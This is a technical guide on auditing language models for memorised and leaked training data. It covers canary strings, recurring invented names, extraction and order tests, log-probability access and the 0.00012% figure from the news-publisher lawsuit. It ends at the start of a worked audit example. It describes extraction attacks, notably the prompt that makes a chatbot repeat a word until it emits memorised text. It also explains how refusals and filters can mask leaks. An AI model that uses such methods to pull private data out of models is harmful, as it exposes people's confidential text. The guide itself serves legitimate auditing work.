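The developer can also check directly whether the canaries are representative. Before training, it randomly withholds some real emails, and afterwards it compares them with the emails it used. If the real emails used in training are easier to detect than canaries with the same number of copies, the canaries understate the risk, and the developer should redesign them before relying on a negative result.

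## Rare fragments that recur across independent sessions

Canaries and matched controls both start from a text the tester already has. Sometimes a tester has only the model's outputs and notices the same odd detail in several of them. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for a sample invoice from a Dutch freight company in 200 separate sessions and find the same nine-digit account number in six of the invoices. The number wasn't in the prompts, and the sessions shared no history. It looks like a real number from the training data, because a number the model made up each time should not repeat.

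### How often random strings repeat

Any n sessions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each session draws one of N equally likely strings, the two strings in a pair match with probability 1/N. As long as repeats are rare, the chance of at least one is therefore about

P(any repeat) ≈ (n²/2) / N

If 200 sessions each produced a random account number from 10⁹ possibilities, the chance of any two matching would be about 1 in 50,000. Six copies of one number would be practically impossible by chance. But repeats mean little when there are few possible strings. If each session's invoice contained one of 250 dates, chosen at random, the 200 sessions would produce about 80 matching pairs.

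The formula assumes that all strings are equally likely, but models don't generate text that way. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 fresh conversations. The passwords looked random, but only 30 of the 50 were different, and one came up 18 times. That password also appeared twice in ten further conversations at the highest temperature the service allows. Strength calculators rated one of the 50 passwords at about 100 bits, which corresponds to a random draw from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely strings. If the model had drawn all 50 that way, the chance of any repeat would have been about 10⁻²⁷.

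If the model gives string i the probability pᵢ, two sessions match with probability Σpᵢ², which equals 1/N only when all the strings are equally likely. A tester can estimate this from the number of times cᵢ that each string appeared:

P(two sessions match) ≈ Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / n(n − 1)

One password appeared 18 times and three others appeared twice each, so the estimate is (18 × 17 + 3 × 2)/(50 × 49), or about 13%. Picking at random from a list of eight passwords would produce repeats about as often.

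*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applied the same formula to the names of characters in stories by 20 models. Without any special instructions, two characters by the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had picked at random from 14 equally likely names. Banning the common names made the models concentrate on others, so a tester can't get rid of recurring inventions by telling the model to avoid the familiar ones.

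### Elias, Elena and other invented people

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They ran five versions of the prompt "Write a story" 1,000 times each on every model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. The names Elias, Mara and Elara appeared in 26.5%, 16.7% and 13.1%. The other six words were professions, such as clockmaker and librarian, and each appeared in 1.9% to 6.6% of the stories.

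The researchers then looked for a source. The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 models, including the data for post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. The table shows how often four of the words occurred per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in web training data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
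| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. The name Elias must appear somewhere in the model's training data, but its frequency there doesn't explain why the model uses it so often. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they didn't test this. They also had no access to the other three companies' training data.

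Invented experts recur too. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models for fictional researchers and other professionals, using 30 prompts of each type. Claude Sonnet 4 named the expert Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two experts, Claude often paired Vasquez with Marcus Chen.

They describe these pairs as far more common than chance, but the evidence varies by model. In Claude Sonnet 4's answers, Vasquez appeared in 60% and Chen in 30%, so if the names were independent, they would appear together in 18%. They appeared together in 23%, a difference of one or two answers. For Claude Opus 4, the figure was 20%, twice the 10% expected. The names appeared together more often than expected in eight of the nine Claude versions, so they are probably linked. A tester who finds the same name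 and colleague in several sessions therefore shouldn't multiply their probabilities as if the names were independent.

Searching the web for a recurring name can reinforce the mistaken belief that the model memorized it from training data. On Zenodo, a research repository operated by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers from journals that don't exist, with Elena Vasquez as the most frequent author. The papers were dated 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their digital identifiers were registered in March or April 2026. A tester who trusted the stated dates could conclude that Vasquez was a real researcher whose work was in the training data. The registration dates suggest instead that a language model already using the name generated the papers.

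### What a stable preference shows

Recurrence shows that the model consistently gives the same fragment a high probability. This tendency may come from the training data even if the fragment is not anyone's record.

Invented software packages show one way this can happen. Programmers build software from packages of existing code, and a model sometimes recommends one that doesn't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined such names for the programming language Rust. Of the invented names that occurred more than ten times, 38.9% clearly came from other systems, such as "queryparser" from Python. The models had learned real names but used them in the wrong place. A recurring account number could likewise be an example from a bank's public instructions that the model has wrongly attached to a company.

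A preference can also come from the rewards that a developer uses in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigated why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word appeared about 80 times as often per response as under other settings. OpenAI found that the reward for this personality had favoured metaphors with creatures, and that the habit had spread to answers without the setting. The mentions did not come from a leaked document, but an outsider couldn't have discovered the reward by counting them.

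### The BIG-bench string

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that every task in BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, contains a canary string so that others can detect whether a model has trained on the tests. Developers can also use the string to filter the files out of their training data. The string is an identifier of a type with about 10³⁶ possible values.

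*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduces the canary string, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and some older models, including GPT-4, also reproduce it. If web search is off and the prompt doesn't contain the string, a single correct answer proves that the model trained on text containing it, because the answer matches a string that existed before training. Repeating the question adds little. Claude also tends to produce the same password across sessions, but that password isn't known to match anything that existed before the model.

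A model that reproduces the BIG-bench canary string didn't necessarily train on the BIG-bench questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* notes that the string also appears in blog posts and in other benchmarks' canaries. The post reports that Google doesn't filter on the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google removes text containing benchmark questions. A blog post that quoted the string but none of the questions would pass this filter. The string alone doesn't support the conclusion in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

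A model's recall of the tests themselves is better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a finding that GPT-4's base model perfectly recalled large portions of code from several of the 19 tasks tested. Similarly, a recurring account number that matches the freight company's records would show that the model had learned the number, but not which document it came from.

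### Designing a recurrence test

The tester should start each session in an empty chat, with memory, search and file access off. The tester should also mix sessions with the tested model and a comparison model in random order, so that a network fault or a change to the service doesn't affect only one of them. The settings must stay the same throughout, since switching on a personality such as Nerdy halfway through could create a recurring fragment. The tester should count identical long answers only once, in case the service reused a stored one. Decoding should be random, since greedy answers to the same prompt would repeat anyway.

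Varying the prompts shows whether the fragment depends on a particular wording. The tester could write 20 different requests for an invoice and use each in ten sessions per model. If all six copies of the account number came from one request, the tester has learned little about how the model responds to the others.

Even if the 200 sessions are perfectly independent, they all come from one model. Running more of them gives a more accurate estimate of how likely the model is to produce the fragment, but it can't show how the model acquired it. To find that out, the tester needs a comparison with something outside the model.

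Another model that can't have seen the data can serve as a control, but Cooper considers changing the model a weaker control than changing the text. One reason is that different models usually invent different names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 16 models invented 205,474 different package names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model. If a tester checked only whether other models produced the same names, most inventions would therefore look suspicious. An older version from the same developer is a closer match, provided its training ended before the confidential document existed. But inventions also change between versions. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

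It is better for the freight company to list its account numbers before the sessions begin and seal the list in the same way as a canary record. A tester who hasn't seen the list runs the sessions and hands over the recurring numbers before the company opens it. Suppose the list has 500 account numbers, which the bank drew at random from all nine-digit numbers. The chance that a number the model invented is on the list is 500/10⁹, or 1 in 2 million. If the tester hands over 20 invented numbers, the chance that any of them matches is about 1 in 100,000.

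As with a canary, this calculation holds for any model because the bank drew the numbers at random. It doesn't work for names, since a freight company may well employ a Marcus Chen even if the model made the name up. The company could instead mix the names of real staff with decoys of similar origin and popularity, then check whether the recurring names match real staff more often than decoys.

A match still leaves the other routes to rule out, such as a published copy or a fault that shows another user's text.

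### Six sessions out of 200

Suppose the account number appears in 6 of 200 sessions with the tested model and in none of 200 sessions with the comparison model. If both models were equally likely to produce it, each of the six sessions could have come from either. The chance that all six came from the tested model is

(200/400) × (199/399) × … × (195/395) ≈ 0.015

This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions in small samples. It is valid only if the tester chose the number before looking at the sessions, however convincing the p-value looks.

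A tester who searches 200 invoices is choosing among thousands of names, amounts and reference numbers. If 3,000 fragments each appeared in six of the 400 sessions, and both models were equally likely to produce each one, about 45 would still appear only with the tested model by chance.

The tester can avoid this problem by splitting the sessions into a discovery half and a confirmation half. With 400 sessions per model, the tester searches the first 200 for recurring fragments, writes down a shortlist and only then looks at the other 200. If the shortlist contains only the account number, and it again appears in six sessions with one model and none with the other, the p-value of 0.015 is valid. With ten fragments on the shortlist, a Bonferroni correction lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.005, and a fragment would have to appear in eight sessions with one model and none with the other.

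Splitting the sessions into discovery and confirmation halves reduces statistical power somewhat. A fragment that appears in 3% of sessions has a 98% chance of appearing at least twice in the discovery half. If it is the only fragment on the shortlist, confirming it requires at least five appearances against none in the confirmation half, which has a 72% chance of happening. A fragment that appears in 0.5% of sessions has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in the discovery half.

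Confirmation proves only that the two models differ, which is normal for invented text. Cooper and colleagues require testers to select controls by the same rule as the candidate, and the tester can apply this idea by running the whole search in reverse. If 40 fragments recur only in the tested model and 38 only in the comparison model, the account number is probably one of many ordinary differences. The tester would need a match with the sealed list to show otherwise.

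### Prior-aware memorisation

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a test that needs no second model. If a model gives a text high probability after many unrelated prompts, the test treats this as a sign that the text is common rather than memorised. For example, a model may give "John Doe" a high probability after "The murder was committed by" because the name is a standard placeholder, even if the model has not memorised that sentence.

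The test counts a training text as memorised only if its prefix p and suffix s meet two conditions:

P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to produce the suffix reasonably often after its own prefix. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens and 0.0001 for suffixes of 50. In the second condition, P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after other prefixes, which they estimated from 5,000 random prefixes in the training data. They set n separately for each model, at the average ratio for suffixes they knew were easy to predict.

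In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. Many of these were the names of well-known places and politicians. Even among texts that occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed the second condition.

To check the test, the researchers retrained a small model without each of 50 phrases in turn and measured how much its probability for the phrase fell. The ratio in the second condition correlated with this drop (0.71), so it is useful for ranking texts. But n doesn't give a known false-positive rate, and the researchers tested only base models. Random web text may not be the right source of prefixes for a chatbot. The tester also needs the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data.

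The test can miss a real secret if the model also produces it after unrelated text. In an extreme case, a developer might train a model so heavily on one randomly chosen nine-digit access code that the model produces it with probability 0.9 after its own prefix and 0.3 after unrelated text. The ratio would be only 3, about the same as Tiwari and colleagues report for some place names, even though a model that never saw the code would give it a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Tiwari and colleagues notice a mild form of this effect in their results, where the ratio levels off for the most strongly memorised phrases, probably because training raises both probabilities.

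This isn't an error by their definition, which covers only memorisation tied to a particular prefix. For confidentiality, though, a secret that comes out after any prompt is worse than one that needs the right prompt. The tester can catch such a secret the same way as a canary, by ranking it among random codes of the same format after the same unrelated prompts.

### Fragments that appear only once

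Most leaked fragments may never recur in a test. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model sometimes switched to unrelated text, including a real person's email signature. They compared the outputs with 9 terabytes of web text and counted exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They obtained more than 10,000 different memorised strings with $200 worth of queries.

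Over 93% of these strings appeared only once, and just 0.05% appeared ten times or more. A tester who examined only recurring fragments would have missed nearly all the strings. Nasr and colleagues identified them by matching the outputs against existing text.

When so many strings appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing rule, which *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) states in its simplest form, estimates the chance that the next output will be new:

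P(next output is new) ≈ strings seen exactly once / total outputs

If we remove one output at random and treat it as the next one, it is new to the rest of the sample only if its string appeared exactly once. The repeat counts that Nasr and colleagues give imply that the next memorised string would have been new roughly 70% to 85% of the time.

Estimating the total number of memorised strings is harder. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking N of them, later catching K, and counting the L that have marks. The estimate is NK/L. It assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but memorised strings aren't equally easy to extract. Suppose half of a model's leaked outputs come from 100 common strings and the other half from 100,000 rare ones. Two samples of 1,000 outputs would each contain about 600 different strings. About 100 strings would appear in both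 samples, and nearly all of those would be common ones. The estimate would be 600 × 600/100, or 3,600, when the true total is 100,100.

Nasr and colleagues estimate the total number of memorised sequences by applying the Good–Turing rule repeatedly, simulating one further output at a time and updating the counts. The estimate is too low when the sample is small. From a billion tokens generated by the open model GPT-Neo 6B, they predicted about 3.6 million unique memorised 50-token sequences, but they found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. For ChatGPT, the method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million sequences. They call this estimate exceptionally poor and, based on how the count grew for GPT-Neo, suggest that the real number is probably in the hundreds of millions.

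The rule also doesn't distinguish leaked strings from invented ones. In Irregular's test, 26 of the 50 passwords appeared exactly once, so the next password had about a 52% chance of being new. That figure measures how varied Claude's invented passwords are, not how many real passwords the model has memorised. To estimate the extent of a leak, a tester should count only the fragments that match a known original.

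## What outside testers can establish without the weights

Many of the tests so far need the probability that a model assigns to a text, and some also need its training data or an earlier checkpoint. An outside tester, who can only query the service, often has none of these. The freight company, for example, may have only the chatbot's answers. How much a tester can establish depends on what the service returns besides answers and how much the developer helps.

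### Text only

A tester who sees only the model's answers can still prove a leak. The company can search the answers for strings it fixed in advance, such as the account numbers on its sealed list or canaries in its documents. A match is as convincing as it would be if the tester had the weights. A long verbatim passage from an unpublished memo is also strong evidence, once the company has ruled out other ways the model could have obtained the text.

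A failure to find anything is harder to interpret. Suppose the model produces the memo's sentence with probability p in each independent session. If the sentence never appears in n attempts, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 answers without the sentence, the company can say p is below about 0.3%. But if p were 0.3%, a rival who asked 500 times would have a 78% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million answers without the sentence.

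The limit also covers only the prompts that the company tried, and an untried prompt could have any probability. If the company spread the 1,000 attempts evenly over 20 prompts, the average probability across them is below 0.3%, but any single prompt had only 50 attempts and could still have a probability of nearly 6%.

Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model reproduces its training text. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested Pythia models on 100,000 sequences from their training data. Longer prompts extracted more text on average, but some sequences came out only after a shorter prompt. Combining the results of slightly different prompts extracted over 20% more than using one kind of prompt, and combining results across checkpoints raised the extraction rate by up to half. A tester should therefore vary the prompts for both the controls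 and the candidates.

Even a good prompt can't bring out text that the model has memorised but almost never produces. Cooper and colleagues had the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, so they could tell that it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts, so a tester who could only sample would almost certainly miss memorised text amounting to more than half of the book. Allowing up to five edits raised the 12.3% to 18.7%.

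Cooper and colleagues propose calling a text "extractably memorised" only if its score exceeds the threshold set by the controls and it appears within a stated number of attempts with a stated probability. They use 100,000 attempts as an illustration. Making that many attempts is slow for an outsider with many texts to test. More and colleagues report that OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 500 GPT-4 queries a minute in September 2024. At that rate, 100,000 attempts take over three hours, and testing 300 memos with one prompt each would take six weeks.

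### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities remove much of this problem, because a tester can measure a probability of 10⁻²¹ directly instead of waiting for the text to appear. But a service may report them only for tokens the model generates. Most tests in this field need them for text the tester supplies, since the model may never generate the memo.

A tester can sometimes work around this if the service lets them write the beginning of the model's answer and lists the most probable next tokens. The tester can then add the memo one token at a time and read the probability of each correct token. A 50-token suffix takes 50 requests. If the correct token isn't on the list, the tester learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

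An outsider who can get log-probabilities for text they supply can run the conformal test, rank canaries and combine weak signals from many documents. These tests support claims about memorisation as well as extraction, and their false-positive rate is known if the controls are good or the assignment was random. An outsider still can't compare the model with one that never saw the memo.

Support for log-probabilities among the major services is patchy:

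- **OpenAI:** Users who ran trial requests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities for generated tokens from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Requests for alternative tokens often caused errors, and other GPT-5 models refused to return any log-probabilities.
- **Google:** The company introduced them for Gemini in July 2025, for the chosen token and its top alternatives, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. They later disappeared. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, and a reply on Google's forum described this as intended for the whole 3.X series.
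- **Anthropic:** The field for log-probabilities is always empty in the interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.
- **Hosts of open-weight models:** The host decides. In TGI, a common program for running such models, the operator has to switch on log-probabilities for supplied text separately, as a user explains in *Add scores output from TGI*.

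Newer models may differ, so a tester should send a trial request before designing a test around this feature.

### The order test

If the leaked material is a dataset, a tester who can see the model's log-probabilities may not need control documents. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that uses the order of the records.

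Suppose the freight company has a file of 1,000 customer complaints in random order. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. A model that did train on it may have learned which complaint follows which, and would then give the file a higher probability in its original order. The basic test has three steps:

1. Join the records in their original order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
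2. Shuffle the records m times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Rank the original among the shuffled versions and compute the p-value in the same way as for control documents.

The order serves the same purpose as a canary's random string. A very small p-value would require an impractical number of shuffles. The model also has to assign the original order a higher probability than nearly all the shuffled versions, which may not happen if some of them are also likely for other reasons, for example because two similar complaints end up side by side.

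Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a version that cuts the file into blocks. With 50 blocks, each would contain 20 complaints. For each block, the tester shuffles the complaints several times and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original. If the model never trained on the file, these 50 differences should average about zero. A t-test, a standard test for an average, measures how surprising the observed average would be in that case. If the differences average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√50, or 0.28, and the p-value is about 0.04. This version has no fixed lower limit on the p-value, but its false-positive rate is only approximate when there are few blocks.

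To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark datasets, most of them cut to about 1,000 examples. They inserted each dataset between 1 and 100 times. The block test gave p-values close to zero for every dataset that appeared at least 10 times, and it sometimes detected a dataset that appeared only twice. They then tested four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The inserted datasets made up about 0.1% of the training data. One company's file would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data, although larger models also memorise more.

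This test works on a confidential dataset if the dataset's original order was random. Most business files are sorted by date, customer or invoice number, and a model may assign a higher probability to the sorted order even if it wasn't trained on the file. To avoid this problem, the company can shuffle each file before sharing it and keep a record of the order. If it gives each supplier a different random order, the test can also show whose copy the developer used. The test doesn't work on the single Rotterdam memo, because the memo's sentences have a natural order.

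The test avoids the objection that Zhang and colleagues illustrated with Harry Potter, because even if other people discuss the complaints in public, they won't reveal that number 318 comes just before number 742. The test fails to detect a leak if the developer split the file into separate records and shuffled them before training.

The test also requires sending the whole confidential file to the service, once in the original order and once for each shuffle. Oren and colleagues used 51 shuffles per block, so the company would send out each complaint 52 times. Given Moore's findings about stolen prompts, the company should do this only with a provider that it would trust with the file anyway.

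### Fine-tuning access

Some services let customers fine-tune a model on their own files without seeing the weights. If the service reports the loss on those files, the loss at the first step shows how well the original model predicts them, even if the service hides log-probabilities. The company could fine-tune separately on the memo and on each control and compare these first losses. The reported figure may be a rounded average over several texts, so this is a coarse measure. After the first step, the fine-tuned model has trained on the memo, so if it later reproduces the memo, that isn't evidence that the original model had learned it.

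The company can also fine-tune the model on unrelated text and then repeat an extraction test. The model can't learn a random account number from that text, so a match with the sealed list would still show that the original model had learned the number, though not that a user of the ordinary chatbot could obtain it.

### Filters, refusals and model changes

A commercial model's output filter may hide a leak by blocking a passage that the model has already generated, or the model itself may refuse to continue a document. If the tester treats candidates and controls alike, neither is likely to cause a false accusation, but both reduce the test's power to detect a leak.

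The tester should record refusals separately instead of counting them as ordinary failures. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attempts end in a refusal and the other 400 don't contain the memo's sentence. Users of the service would see the sentence in fewer than 0.3% of attempts. Among attempts the model answers, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%. Neither figure limits how much the model has memorised, since the refusals may have hidden memorised text.

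Operators also add instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't see. The system prompt can change the probability of every answer, and it differs between a chatbot and the same model offered to programmers. Testers who want to know about the model itself should use the programmers' interface, where they usually write the system prompt themselves. They have to use the chatbot to find out what the public can see.

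The model behind a name can change during a test. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the name "chat-latest" to a newer version on 24 June 2026. A tester can avoid this by requesting a version with a fixed date, but providers eventually shut those versions down. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5 models. Nobody can repeat a test on a model that no longer runs, so the tester should save every request and answer with its time and model name.

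A statistical test can reveal changes that the operator doesn't announce. Before and after the main experiment, the tester sends the same 20 short questions 50 times each, such as a request to name a colour, and measures how much the frequencies of the answers differ. The tester then shuffles the labels "before" and "after" within each question 999 times. If four of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, and something has probably changed, though it may be the system prompt rather than the model.

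A high p-value doesn't prove that the model stayed the same, since a small update might not affect these questions. The tester should also send candidates and controls in random order throughout, so that an update affects both groups alike.

### Results on production models

These obstacles haven't stopped researchers from extracting training data from commercial services. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered over 10,000 memorised strings from ChatGPT. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model is obsolete, but it still shows how little a model's ordinary behaviour can reveal about what it has memorised. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the model produced training data at 150 times its normal rate during the attack.

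Rijo also describes a larger result from January 2026, by Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, who tested four production systems on well-known books. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over 70% from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and about 4% from GPT-4.1. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words, a match so long that the choice of controls hardly matters.

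GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the ends of chapters, so its 4% depends on both how much it had memorised and how well its safeguards worked. The figure is therefore not good evidence that it memorised less than the other models. The web contains many copies of this famous novel and quotations from it, so these results don't show that the models would reproduce a memo that appeared only once in their training data.

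### How often leaks occur in ordinary use

Experiments like these show that a leak is possible with deliberate effort. A tester has to use ordinary prompts to find out how often leaks happen in normal use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 everyday writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text, ignoring any text already in the prompt.

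Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the generated text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. Fifty characters is only about eight English words, and many of the matches were common phrases. Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of the answers containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

Aerni and colleagues used two comparisons to separate memorisation from common wording. Text that people wrote for the same kinds of task overlapped less with the web than the models' text did, apart from some that was plainly plagiarised. The models' news articles also overlapped almost twice as much when they covered events from before training ended as when they covered later events. Memorisation therefore explains part of the overlap, though the web probably also contains more text about the older events for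 the articles to match.

Factual writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and overlap reached 27% for encyclopedia entries. A single leakage rate for a model is therefore an average over whatever its users ask. This method can't detect leaked confidential documents, because the originals aren't on the public web. The owner would have to search the model's answers for text from its own documents.

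### The 0.00012% figure

The most widely quoted leakage rate comes from such a search. In a lawsuit by the New York Times and other news publishers, both sides received a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that its expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, which is a rate of 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and the longest matches were 29 and 43 words. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the rate for the books in a related case at no more than 0.00007%.

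The publishers dispute the sample. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and replaced about 10% of those selected for the sample, leaving too few in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. They also complain that OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the court called "unusable", before producing a version with fewer. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

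PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the figure in October. According to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), the judge had not yet ruled on the main claims in mid-November.

A shortage of web-search conversations in the sample matters little for measuring what the weights leak, because text from a fetched page isn't evidence of memorisation. Deletions could matter more, because the measured rate would be too low if people who obtained copied articles were more likely to delete those conversations. The low figures from the publishers' experts support OpenAI, but they have the same flaws if the experts searched the same sample.

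Even if the sample is fair, the rate is easy to misread. With 24 matches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.00008% to 0.00018%. The denominator includes conversations about unrelated topics, such as recipes and homework. If 1 in 1,000 conversations concerned the publishers' articles, and all the matches came from those conversations, the rate among them would be 0.12%. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation, the same overall rate would produce about 1,200 matches.

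The definition of a match can change the measured rate even more than the choice of sample can. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations (about 0.7%) with Microsoft's Copilot shared at least 16 words with the publishers' articles. Under a stricter rule, Microsoft counted only 24 responses, or 0.0003%. The looser rule gives a rate about 2,500 times as high, though some of its matches may be quotations or text from web searches.

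OpenAI's brief also reports deliberate tests. Its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in over 68,000 outputs. By the 3/n rule, the average rate for such prompts is at most about 0.004%, and that limit is 37 times the rate OpenAI reports for ordinary conversations. When the expert tried to force reproduction of 19 articles, the models produced 2.3% of their content on average. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on models the public can't use, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

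The 2.3% is the share of an article's text that somebody can extract by trying, and the 0.00012% is the share of all conversations in which a match occurred, so the two figures are compatible. A regulator assessing harm to the public might reasonably start with the rate in ordinary use. The freight company should care more about the result of deliberate attempts, because a rival who wants to know about Rotterdam may try to extract that information.

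### Whether outside access is enough for an audit

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should have access to a model's internal workings and to information about its training and deployment, not just the ability to query it. The results for *The Da Vinci Code* support this argument, since an auditor who could only sample would have missed most of what the model had memorised. An auditor without the weights also can't tell whether a clean result comes from the model or from a filter that somebody may later remove.

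An auditor with only the weights would miss leaks through retrieval, stored prompts or other users' sessions. Queries test the service people use, and the results don't depend on the developer's honesty. Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict access, because weights are valuable and conversation logs contain users' private text.

Outside access is therefore enough to prove some leaks, but it is too weak to certify that a model has none. A certificate needs the developer's cooperation, and each form of cooperation closes a different gap:

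| Help from the developer | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for supplied text | Memorisation too weak to find by sampling | Whether the controls are well matched |
| A fixed version without filters | Whether filters or updates were hiding a leak | What users of the filtered service see |
| Confirmed training dates | That a newer text can't be a member | Whether an older text is a member |
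| A search of the training data | Whether the text or a near-copy is a member | Whether the model memorised it |
| A checkpoint from before the text, or a retrained model | How predictable the text was without it | How often users would see it |
| A search of conversation logs | How often the text has reached users | What a determined user could extract |

For a single memo, searching the training data is the most useful of these, because no outside test can reliably detect a text that appeared once. A search can also identify far more texts than querying the models could. In the news lawsuit, OpenAI says the publishers' experts place 6.3 million of the 10.8 million disputed articles in the training data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

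The same lawsuit shows why testers have to check whether the developer is cooperating. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data, so the publishers' experts had to search it on OpenAI's laptops in a room in San Francisco. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI interrupted the searches, that its engineers erased some of the results, and that it had already searched for the publishers' articles itself.

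A company that asks a developer to search the training data for a confidential memo can also submit sentences from public web pages that the data almost certainly contains. If the search misses those sentences, failing to find the memo is only weak evidence that it is absent. To avoid handing over the memo, the company can send a hash of every eight-word sequence in it. A near-copy with one changed word would still match on some of the sequences, and the developer would learn the wording only of sequences that it already had or could guess.

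## A worked audit from registration to report

In this invented case, a law firm uploaded 300 confidential memos to a vendor's document-search tool in 2024, under a contract that forbade the vendor from training on them. In 2026, the vendor released a drafting assistant built on its own model, and one of the firm's lawyers saw it suggest a settlement figure that resembled one in an uploaded memo. The firm can prompt the assistant and read its answers, but it can't see log-probabilities. It also has thousands of similar memos that it never shared.

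### Decisions before the first query

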